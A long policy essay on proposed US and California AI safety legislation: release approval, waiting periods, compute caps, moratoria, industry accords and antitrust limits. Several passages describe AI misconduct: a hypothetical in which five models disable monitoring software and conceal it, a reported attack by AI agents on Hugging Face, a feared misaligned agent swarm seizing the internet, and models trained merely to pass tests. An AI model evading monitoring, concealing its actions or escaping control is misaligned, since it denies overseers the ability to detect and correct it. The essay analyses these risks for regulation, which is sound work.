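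### What the live proposals would add

Negotiators have described the terms of a Senate bill to reporters but have not published the text. According to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), the bill would create a duty of care, a legal obligation to design AI products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. According to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026), the commerce secretary could also ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, which would put part of the burden of proof on the company.

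The main dispute is over who would run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell wants scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by September 29. Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

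Anthropic's draft bill would give the government less freedom to act. Outside evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Tech Times UK notes that a two-month assessment could therefore delay the warning by two months. Only a federal judge could then suspend the model's release or use, at the department's request. The draft would also prevent other federal agencies from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use under the framework.

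A judge would be a useful check on officials who gave no reasons, a problem Anthropic had just experienced. But the draft is narrower than what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for in public. According to The Next Web, he wanted an equivalent of the FAA, with power to block a release outright. The FAA grounded the MAX without having to persuade a judge and without knowing that another crash was imminent.

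Members of Congress have since proposed stronger bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external deployment, and would let the commerce secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, her Republican partner on the July version, has not formally joined the new one.

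The July version of the FRONTIER Act defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now or soon, even if the disaster itself is not close. An official could therefore act on a model with a material chance of escaping control at some unknown date. If Anthropic's draft left "imminent" undefined, a judge might require evidence that the escape itself was near.

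The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* (2026) would require independent safety testing before developers use or deploy frontier systems, and would ban the most dangerous systems. The institute had earlier recommended that developers bear the burden of proving a system suitable for release, and that auditors have authority to prohibit its release.

A law can require developers to have their models tested without requiring the models to pass. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would forbid developers to deploy an advanced model unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. A developer that cooperated fully could still deploy a model that did badly in the tests.

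| Proposal | What would stop a model | Models used internally | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | The government judges it unsafe, subject to challenge in court | The reported power concerns release | States could not enforce their own laws on certain AI risks |
| Anthropic's draft | A judge suspends it because of a foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe | Probably covered, because a judge could suspend "use" | Overrides some rules on disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluation |
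| AI Threat Prevention Act | The developer has not had it tested, or it is among the banned systems | Covered, because testing must come before use | The institute has urged Congress to let states go further |
| MONITOR Act | It has no approval | The approval rule concerns release | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act | It fails government standards, or the commerce secretary orders a halt | Covered | Stronger state laws survive |
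| FRONTIER Act, revised | The government finds it dangerous | Verifiers would examine internal use under the July version | Stronger state laws survive |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | No clear power to enforce an auditor's findings | Audits cover the company's risk controls | Overrides laws "specifically regulating" AI development for three years |

### What would happen to state laws

Supporters of pre-emption, in which Congress overrides state law, argue that developers need one set of rules. Representative Scott Peters praised the July FRONTIER Act for offering uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Uniform rules would help with a sector-wide danger, because a developer could not escape them by moving to another state. But uniformity would add little safety if the federal rules were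 too weak to stop any developer.

The Great American AI Act draft would pre-empt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, and it defines development to include testing a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. A state law requiring approval before release would therefore probably be invalid, even though it concerned deployment. Bullock expects courts to consider what a law does as well as its wording. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do.

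On that reading, Bullock thinks the draft would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, as well as laws with other purposes, such as Texas's ban on developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. Some laws on chatbots for children might also be overridden, if companies could obey them only by changing how they train their models. He considers the loss of future laws more important, because states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws and could not respond to new dangers for three years.

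Bullock nevertheless calls the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed by July. Serious regulation will probably need the federal government's staff and expertise, which take years to build. The draft would give a federal agency $100 million a year and the authority to write detailed rules for auditors. Bullock would accept replacing state rules on audits, transparency and incidents with federal rules on the same subjects, but he worries that the draft gives up much more than that in return for audits whose findings developers might be free to ignore.

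Congress has since moved towards his position. The July FRONTIER Act limited pre-emption to three functions, as the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes, and none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared would override stronger state laws. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act call it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. After its draft leaked, Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

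### If every developer failed on the same day

Suppose examiners give the newest models from five developers access to a simulated company network. All five models disable the monitoring software and hide what they have done. Nobody has been hurt. The models have been on sale for months, and no developer knows how to fix the problem.

Release approval would do little at first, because the models are already released. It would prevent the developers from releasing successors with the same fault, but officials would need a separate power to withdraw the current models. A rule like Hawley and Blumenthal's would not help either, since all five companies had taken the test. The ban in the AI Threat Prevention Act would apply only if the failure put the models among the systems it prohibits.

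Under a duty of care, each company could argue that it had acted reasonably because it took the same precautions as everyone else. American courts do not have to accept this argument. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios to receive weather reports. Most tugs did not carry such radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible anyway, because a whole industry may lag in adopting "new and available devices". But no device is available to fix the fault in AI models, so a court would have to decide whether the reasonable step was to stop using them.

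Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluators would report only if they thought the failure amounted to an imminent danger of a specified kind. Those kinds include evading a developer's controls, but a simulated escape may not prove that a catastrophe is near. Even if the evaluators did report, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge to stop each model.

Separate cases could also produce an uneven result. If the government had an 80% chance of winning each of five cases, and the results were independent, it would have only a 33% chance of winning them all. Any developer that won could sell its model to the customers of those that lost. With a single rule for all five, the government would have an 80% chance of winning one case, but if it lost, every model would stay in use. In practice, the results of separate cases would not be independent, because all five would rest on much the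 same evidence. The more the cases had in common, the closer the chance of winning them all would be to 80%.

The SAFE AI Act deals with this situation better than the other proposals because the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost as soon as it became law. The secretary would need to find a serious and immediate danger, and five models that could defeat monitoring would be a reasonable basis for that finding. Most of the Act's other measures would take effect only after 18 months, so until then the secretary could stop the models but might have no official standard for deciding when to let them return.

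An order to all five developers could restrict only some of what they do. Officials could bar the faulty models from running as unsupervised agents but let people keep using them as chatbots, if the tests showed that this was safe. Customers could also go back to older models that had passed the tests. Without such options, officials might be reluctant to act at all because of the disruption to businesses and hospitals.

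The order would also have to cover dangerous internal use. Otherwise, five developers under pressure to repair their models might use the same models to design the repairs. They would still need some access to study the fault, so examiners could permit work on isolated computers. The FAA's 2019 order similarly allowed flights without passengers so that airlines could move the aircraft to storage and Boeing could test repairs. Examiners could let each developer resume once its model passed a new test. The first to pass would have the market to itself for a while, which would give developers a strong incentive to repair the fault, but an equally strong incentive to train a model just to pass the test.

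A temporary order must last until officials can replace it with a permanent rule. If the order expired after 90 days and the rule took 180, all five developers could resume work for three months without having repaired anything.

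## Slowing or stopping the whole sector

A government can also slow every developer's work (pacing) or stop it (a moratorium) without waiting for a particular model to fail a test.

A limit on every developer addresses the main reason they give for not slowing down alone, which is that competitors would pull ahead. Karnofsky expected some of Anthropic's competitors to treat a pause as an opportunity. If a rule slows all of them equally, a cautious company can obey it without falling behind. But each company will want evidence that the others are obeying too. According to Scientific American, when Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, it thought all the leading laboratories would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he didn't believe Anthropic really wanted to slow down.

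A law of this kind has to specify what it limits, how to measure it, how long the limit lasts and what would end it. For instance, it might bar developers from using more than a quarter of their computing power for research, as measured by audited logs, for two years or until examiners find that monitoring systems catch 99% of planted sabotage attempts. A limit with only an end date would expire even if nothing had become safer, while one that ended only when developers met a condition nobody knew how to meet could become permanent.

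### Amodei's two essays

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

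He proposed three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Companies and governments in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He did not propose halting training.

His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this plan into five principles for legislation:

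1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it begins to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models. The government can block a release, or internal training and use, through a defined administrative process.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside assessors check that a company's safety practices work as described.
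4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company has to wait before using a much stronger model to improve future ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Once models reach certain capabilities, companies may not train or deploy them without matching improvements in safety and security.

The speed limit would delay a developer even if evaluators had found nothing wrong, whereas the fifth principle would delay only developers whose safeguards had fallen behind. Under the fifth principle, someone would therefore have to judge whether those safeguards were good enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports the first three principles and likes the idea of a wait, but would rather cap the computing power used for AI research than rely on capability thresholds. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress.

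Amodei also wants federal law to let states go further in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they comply with that law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points. He is less impressed by Amodei's claim that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practices. He argues that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to set this example, and that even its best practices are badly inadequate for what it is building.

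### A wait between models

Amodei suggests an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. During the wait, a company could not use its new model to make future models more capable, but it could keep using older ones.

Suppose a developer has just completed a model and always starts the next one immediately, using its newest model to help. If each model takes 120 days to build, the developer would complete six more over the next two years (730 days).

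Suppose the law imposes a 90-day wait after each model, including the one just completed. If the developer did nothing during the wait, each new model would take 210 days and it would complete only three. More plausibly, it would keep working with the older model. If that work went two-thirds as fast, the developer would do 60 days' worth of work during the wait and the other 60 days' worth afterwards. Each model would then take 150 days, so it would complete four.

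| Rule | Days per model | Models completed in two years |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | 120 | 6 |
| 14-day wait, work continues with the older model | About 125 | 5 |
| 90-day wait, work continues with the older model | 150 | 4 |
| 90-day wait, no work during the wait | 210 | 3 |

If only one company waited 90 days and continued with its older model, an otherwise identical rival would be two models ahead after two years. If both waited, each would complete four models.

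The wait matters more if AI makes each generation faster to build. Suppose each model cuts the building time for the next by a fifth, from 120 days to 96, then 77, and so on. The total never reaches 600 days, so if nothing else limited the developer, it could complete an unlimited number of models in less than two years. In practice, the time needed for large training runs would prevent this. But if the developer had to stop work for 90 days after each model, it would complete only four in two years even without that limit. It would complete more if it could keep working with older models during the wait, which Amodei's proposal allows.

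Lifland's forecasts suggest a modest benefit. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, beginning in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He describes these estimates as highly uncertain. The assumption about small improvements is generous, because Amodei's wait covers only models with *significantly* greater capabilities. Unless officials measured each new model against the last one that had completed its wait, a developer could avoid the rule by making many small improvements.

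Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, but lets staff use the new model for safety and security work during that time. It has also postponed the main training run for its next model from November until at least January, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports the postponement. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, and Lifland estimates that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. He expects a larger effect from the 14-day wait, which he estimates would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up.

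The mathematician Olle Häggström was nearly speechless at how little Anthropic had offered, which was a wait of 14 days for each new generation of Claude. He supposes that six more generations might be enough to reach the level he fears, in which case the waits would add at most 84 days (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Amodei himself calls the wait a first small step.

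### Limits on computing power and capability

A cap on computing power for AI research would slow developers even if AI had replaced their human researchers, because those AI systems would also need chips to run and to test ideas. The cap would not require anyone to judge how capable or safe a model was.

The cap could limit the amount of computing power a company uses for research, or the share of its total. Under a 30% share cap, a company with a million chips could use 300,000 for research. If it bought another million, it could use 600,000, so its research could speed up without breaking the rule. Regulators would have to halve the share to keep the amount constant. A share cap also favours companies with many customers, since they can run more research than a laboratory that sells little.

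Either version depends on developers honestly reporting how they use their computing. The same chips may serve customers during the day and researchers at night, and staff could do research through the service their company sells to the public. Auditors would need to know what the computing was for as well as who paid for it.

A rule requiring companies to devote a share of their computing to safety would slow other research only if it took chips they would otherwise have used for that research. It would mainly increase the amount of safety work. Companies would have an incentive to relabel ordinary research as safety research, and sometimes the label would be reasonable. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer but also more useful for building its successor.

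Regulators could instead limit capability itself, if they could measure it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies use pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before it receives further training. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word or word fragment that actually came next. It falls as the model's predictions improve. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a loss of about 1.39, while one that always gives it one in three has a loss of about 1.10.

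Under one proposal, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Unlike a simple wait, this proposal includes a condition for lifting each limit. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed it and published his company's figures in response. But Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its models much better at AI research. The companies would also have to test their models on the same text for their figures to be comparable.

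### California's bills

On December 7, 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which combines most of the measures above. Developers would publish monthly reports showing how much of their computing power went to reducing risks, to research and to serving customers, and independent evaluators would check the figures. The state's Office of Emergency Services could cap the computing power used for frontier research, require that a minimum share go to safety, and delay or limit the internal use of models that automate AI research. Mowshowitz thinks the bill might allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, and even on how far.

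Becker intends the bill to cover the five fastest-moving laboratories, but he has not named them. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) described the research cap and the wait as requirements that the office would review every quarter. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the office could act only after making regulatory findings and considering less burdensome options. If so, a developer might face no limit at first, and could challenge the findings in court once the office imposed one. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) also reported that the office might have to try working with companies on alternatives before intervening.

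Even quarterly review, which would be quick for a regulator, would be slow for this industry. If developers released new models every two months, the office might set limits based on models the developers had already replaced.

Mowshowitz supports SB 27, although a year ago he would have been too worried about officials enforcing such a law badly or too aggressively to support one. He now thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away and no longer finds it credible to wait for Congress. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI backs the bill based on what he has heard about it. Roon, a pseudonymous AI researcher, has mixed feelings because he dislikes caps set as a share of computing power.

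SB 27 may take effect too late. Thomas Woodside, whose group sponsors the bill, told his followers that full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, according to Newsweek. An ordinary California bill enacted that year would take effect on January 1, 2028. The legislature can make a law effective immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote in each house. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, have expressed support for new AI measures, but that support doesn't commit either of them to signing this bill.

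Another bill introduced that day, SB 11, would go further. Mowshowitz calls it an outright moratorium. It appears to be Senator Jerry McNerney's proposal for a temporary pause on developing recursive self-improvement. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) described a package of bills combining a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI with safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. Such a pause would let companies keep selling their existing models. They might also be able to train better ones, depending on how much the law let them use AI, which already does much of the work of developing new models.

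### A complete stop

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent national ban on superintelligence. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). According to the magazine Reason, the Act would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason objected that the Act would criminalise models already in use.

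Banning precursors makes some sense, because a law against superintelligence alone might apply only after somebody had built it. But the broader the list of precursors, the more ordinary products it will cover. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again demanded a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek.

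Häggström thinks slowing down is the wrong response when no one knows how close the danger is. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, where driving slower still takes the car over the edge. The comparison is persuasive if developers cannot tell how close they are to a dangerous capability, but less so if testing improves as they go, since slowing down would then give them more time to notice the danger and stop.

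Lifland also wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, but he would use the pause to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, and that the United States' lead over China is much less than that. If negotiations failed because China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei rejects a pause but believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well.

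### Two earlier pauses

In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. American government laboratories had recently mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, and a forgotten store of smallpox had turned up. Privately funded scientists could legally continue, though the government asked them to stop too.

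The pause affected 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later let 10 of them go ahead. Meanwhile, the government commissioned a study of the risks and benefits and asked an advisory board for recommendations. In December 2017 it lifted the pause and introduced a procedure for a panel of officials to review the riskiest proposals before they were funded.

The three-year pause had a plan and ended with a new policy, but the policy had problems. In 2019 the journal *Science* revealed that the panel had approved two bird flu projects without announcing it. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the policy did not make clear enough which experiments needed review. President Trump ordered another suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025.

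Japan's nuclear shutdown was larger and less deliberate. Before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the country had 54 reactors, which supplied more than a quarter of its electricity. After the accident, operators shut them down one by one for routine inspections, and the national government and local leaders were unwilling to let them restart. By May 2012 none was running, though nobody had ordered all of them to close. Two restarted that summer, but operators shut them down again in September 2013.

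Japan's parliament created a new nuclear regulator in 2012. Its stricter rules, which took effect in July 2013, required better protection against earthquakes and tsunamis and more backup power. The regulator assessed each reactor separately, and the first to restart under the new rules did so in August 2015. By the end of 2024 only 14 had restarted, and operators had decided to close 21 permanently, including all ten at the two Fukushima plants. In November 2024 the regulator refused a restart for the first time, at the Tsuruga plant, because the operator could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor.

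The restart rules were binding, but the shutdown also did harm. Japan burned more imported gas, oil and coal, and electricity prices rose. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that higher prices led people to use less heating, and that the additional deaths in cold weather outnumbered those from the accident itself. The shutdown may have prevented another accident, so this does not prove that it was wrong, but it is a good reason to count the harm from stopping as well as from continuing.

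An AI regulator could copy Japan's reactor-by-reactor approach and let each developer resume once it met the new standard. But a reactor changes little in the year after it passes inspection, while a developer might replace its model several times in that period. The developer would therefore need to keep meeting the standard after it resumed.

### Objections to slowing down

Amodei points out that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. AI companies have used models for years to write routine code and make their chips run more efficiently. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor without any human involvement or understanding. Much AI research already falls between the two. In one open-ended safety research project, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar time, according to Noahpinion. A law that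 banned "recursive self-improvement" without defining it could cover all of this work or almost none of it.

With a waiting period or a cap on computing power, officials would not have to decide when self-improvement begins. They would still have to define AI research and decide which models are significantly stronger, and companies would dispute both definitions. But a rough numerical limit that auditors can check is probably better than an exact definition they cannot apply. Speed limits, for example, are useful even though no exact speed separates safe from dangerous driving.

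A halt could also lead to a dangerous jump in capability when it ended. Suppose companies stopped training for two years but kept buying chips, doubling their computing power each year, while researchers tripled the efficiency of training each year. When training resumed, the companies would have four times the computing power and could use it nine times as efficiently, which is equivalent to 36 times the computing power. They might then skip several generations of models that would have revealed problems on a smaller scale.

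This is a good argument against ending a halt all at once. Regulators could instead let the effective computing power of the largest training run double every six months, which would spread the 36-fold increase over about two and a half years. They could also limit research during the halt so fewer improvements accumulated. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they knew they could not use them immediately, though they might buy more if they expected the limit to collapse.

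Delay would also postpone AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The hypothetical AI system described earlier saves 50,000 lives a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing a million people. Postponing it for six months would lose 25,000 lives that its treatments would have saved and avoid an average of 5,000 deaths from disasters, for a net loss of 20,000 lives. If developers used the time to halve the danger, the system would kill an average of 5,000 fewer people a year after that, which would make up for the loss within four years. The loss would be permanent if they learned nothing. Slowing research would also leave existing models available, so the public would lose only the additional benefits of newer ones.

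David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Karpf, writing from a very different political position, had made much the same complaint. An equal limit on every company would tend to preserve companies' current market positions, which is obviously in the market leader's interest.

Mowshowitz replies that California's bills meaningfully restrict only frontier laboratories, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be at a disadvantage. This is a strong answer to the charge of regulatory capture, because smaller companies could catch up while the leaders waited. But exempting smaller companies creates a safety problem, because if the sixth-fastest laboratory was free to use its newest models immediately, it could eventually overtake the five that SB 27 is meant to cover. Regulators would have to bring it under the limit first,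 and it would then have the same complaint as the leaders.

A pause can also come too early to be useful. Amodei thought the calls for one in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He regards current models as an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong. This is a fair reason to slow down later rather than earlier, although a pause in 2023 could have given governments time to write laws and train inspectors before they needed them.

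The time is most likely to be wasted if a law stops work without requiring anything else. A better law would tell developers and officials how to use it. For example, developers might have to show that they could detect deliberate concealment by their models, while the regulator recruited people able to check. If developers couldn't show this by the deadline, officials would have to extend the limit or lift it without the evidence they had asked for, so the law should specify in advance which they would do.

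## Agreements among developers, antitrust law and insurance

Developers could also agree to slow down without waiting for legislation, though the agreement might be illegal. Whether it held would depend mainly on what each company wanted and how much it could see of its rivals' work.

### A game with two developers

In this example with made-up numbers, two equally advanced developers, A and B, compete for a market worth 100 units. If both slow down or both race, they split the market equally. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Over the next two years, the chance of a catastrophe is 2% if both slow down, 10% if one races and 15% if both do. Each company counts a catastrophe as a loss of 200, so if both slow down, each can expect 50 − 0.02 × 200 = 46. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

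| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 46, 46 | 0, 60 |
| A races | 60, 0 | 20, 20 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whether B slows down (60 against 46) or races (20 against 0). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 20 each, although both could have had 46 if both had slowed down.

Suppose A promises to slow down for as long as B does, and to race as soon as it catches B racing. Suppose also that the payoffs build up evenly over the two years. If B cheats and A notices after three months, B gets payoffs at the rate of 60 for one quarter and 20 for the other seven, which averages 25. It would have got 46 by keeping its word. B benefits from cheating only if it can hide it for about 16 months or longer. A conditional promise can therefore work between two companies that distrust each other, if each can inspect the other often enough.

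The promise is much weaker if a head start is permanent. If A could never catch up, B would keep 80% of the market even after A started racing again. B would then get 80 − 0.15 × 200 = 50, which is more than 46, so A's threat would not deter it. Recursive self-improvement could make a head start permanent, because the first company to achieve it might stay ahead indefinitely. An agreement with a known end date has a similar problem, since neither company has much to lose by cheating in the last few weeks.

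The promise also fails if B would rather win than see both companies slow down. Suppose B expects to take 70% of the market in an open race and counts a catastrophe as a loss of only 100. Both slowing down is then worth 48 to B and both racing is worth 55, so B prefers the race A threatens to the slowdown A offers. A fine of more than 7 for racing would change B's mind. Evidence might also change it if it led B to count a catastrophe as a loss of 200, as A does, because racing would then be worth only 40 to B and slowing down 46.

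Karnofsky argues that some companies not far behind the frontier, which he does not name, are like this second version of B because they would treat another developer's pause as an opportunity. But a company in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma would do the same, since it gets 60 by racing alone. To tell the two kinds of company apart, someone would have to offer them a joint slowdown with inspections and see who refused. Karnofsky also thinks the leader in a race can most credibly offer a draw, which is a reason for Anthropic or OpenAI to make the offer while it is ahead.

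With more companies, a single refusal can spoil the agreement. If each of five developers had a 90% chance of preferring a joint slowdown, and their preferences were independent, the chance that all five would prefer it would be 59%. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors has the same weakness.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from six American companies signed on September 29, 2026, contains no promise to slow down. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for SpaceXAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed. Microsoft and Amazon did not. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the document is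 two pages long, including a page of signatures.

The text, much of which appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also ensures that models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
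2. **An internal checking team.** This team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law "over time". The accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore it and names no one to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei considered it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety.

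A company could satisfy the accord and still be dangerous. The auditor has to judge whether controls work *as intended*, so a company could pass with controls intended to do very little. The company also chooses its own auditor. The Gujarati factories did too, and their auditors reported a small fraction of the true violations. The auditor's findings go to the board, and none of the four layers requires the company to show them to the public or the government. The accord's most useful effect may be that Meta and SpaceXAI, which outsiders have rarely examined, have agreed to be audited.

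The administration has since added some supervision. On the day of the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Within a week he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

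The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that task force officials then met all six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on December 6 that the companies had agreed to hire their outside auditors by December 31 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The companies therefore had three months just to hire an auditor, and any findings will come later, but a deadline lets outsiders see which companies have missed it.

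Earlier voluntary programmes have a mixed record. Several companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework had not done so by the end of 2025. American chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that Responsible Care members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members.

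The American nuclear industry did better with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which it founded in 1979 to inspect members' plants. But the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner a scathing letter, and the company's top two executives soon left.

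### What antitrust law forbids

An agreement that actually limited AI development could violate antitrust law, a risk the accord mostly avoids. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Violations can be crimes, and customers who sue successfully receive three times their losses. When competitors simply agree to produce less, courts usually treat the agreement as illegal without considering the reasons for it, because producing less tends to raise prices. A promise to train fewer or weaker models could look very similar to such an agreement.

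Antitrust law also covers agreements about how quickly a technology improves. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike those companies, AI developers would be holding back a more dangerous technology rather than a safer one. But an American waiver would not protect them from foreign regulators such as the European Commission.

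Companies can make an illegal agreement without writing anything down. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema manager sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all of them as recipients and asking them to impose restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The distributors accepted the main demands, and the Supreme Court allowed the trial judge to infer a conspiracy without direct evidence that they had spoken to one another. A public call for every laboratory to slow down, followed by announcements that each was doing so, could look similar.

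Similar behaviour alone does not establish an illegal agreement. A company may slow down because it fears an accident, or even because it expects its rivals to follow, as long as it decides independently. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, not merely that competitors acted alike. Anthropic's decision to pause general releases of new advanced models would be lawful if it made that decision alone.

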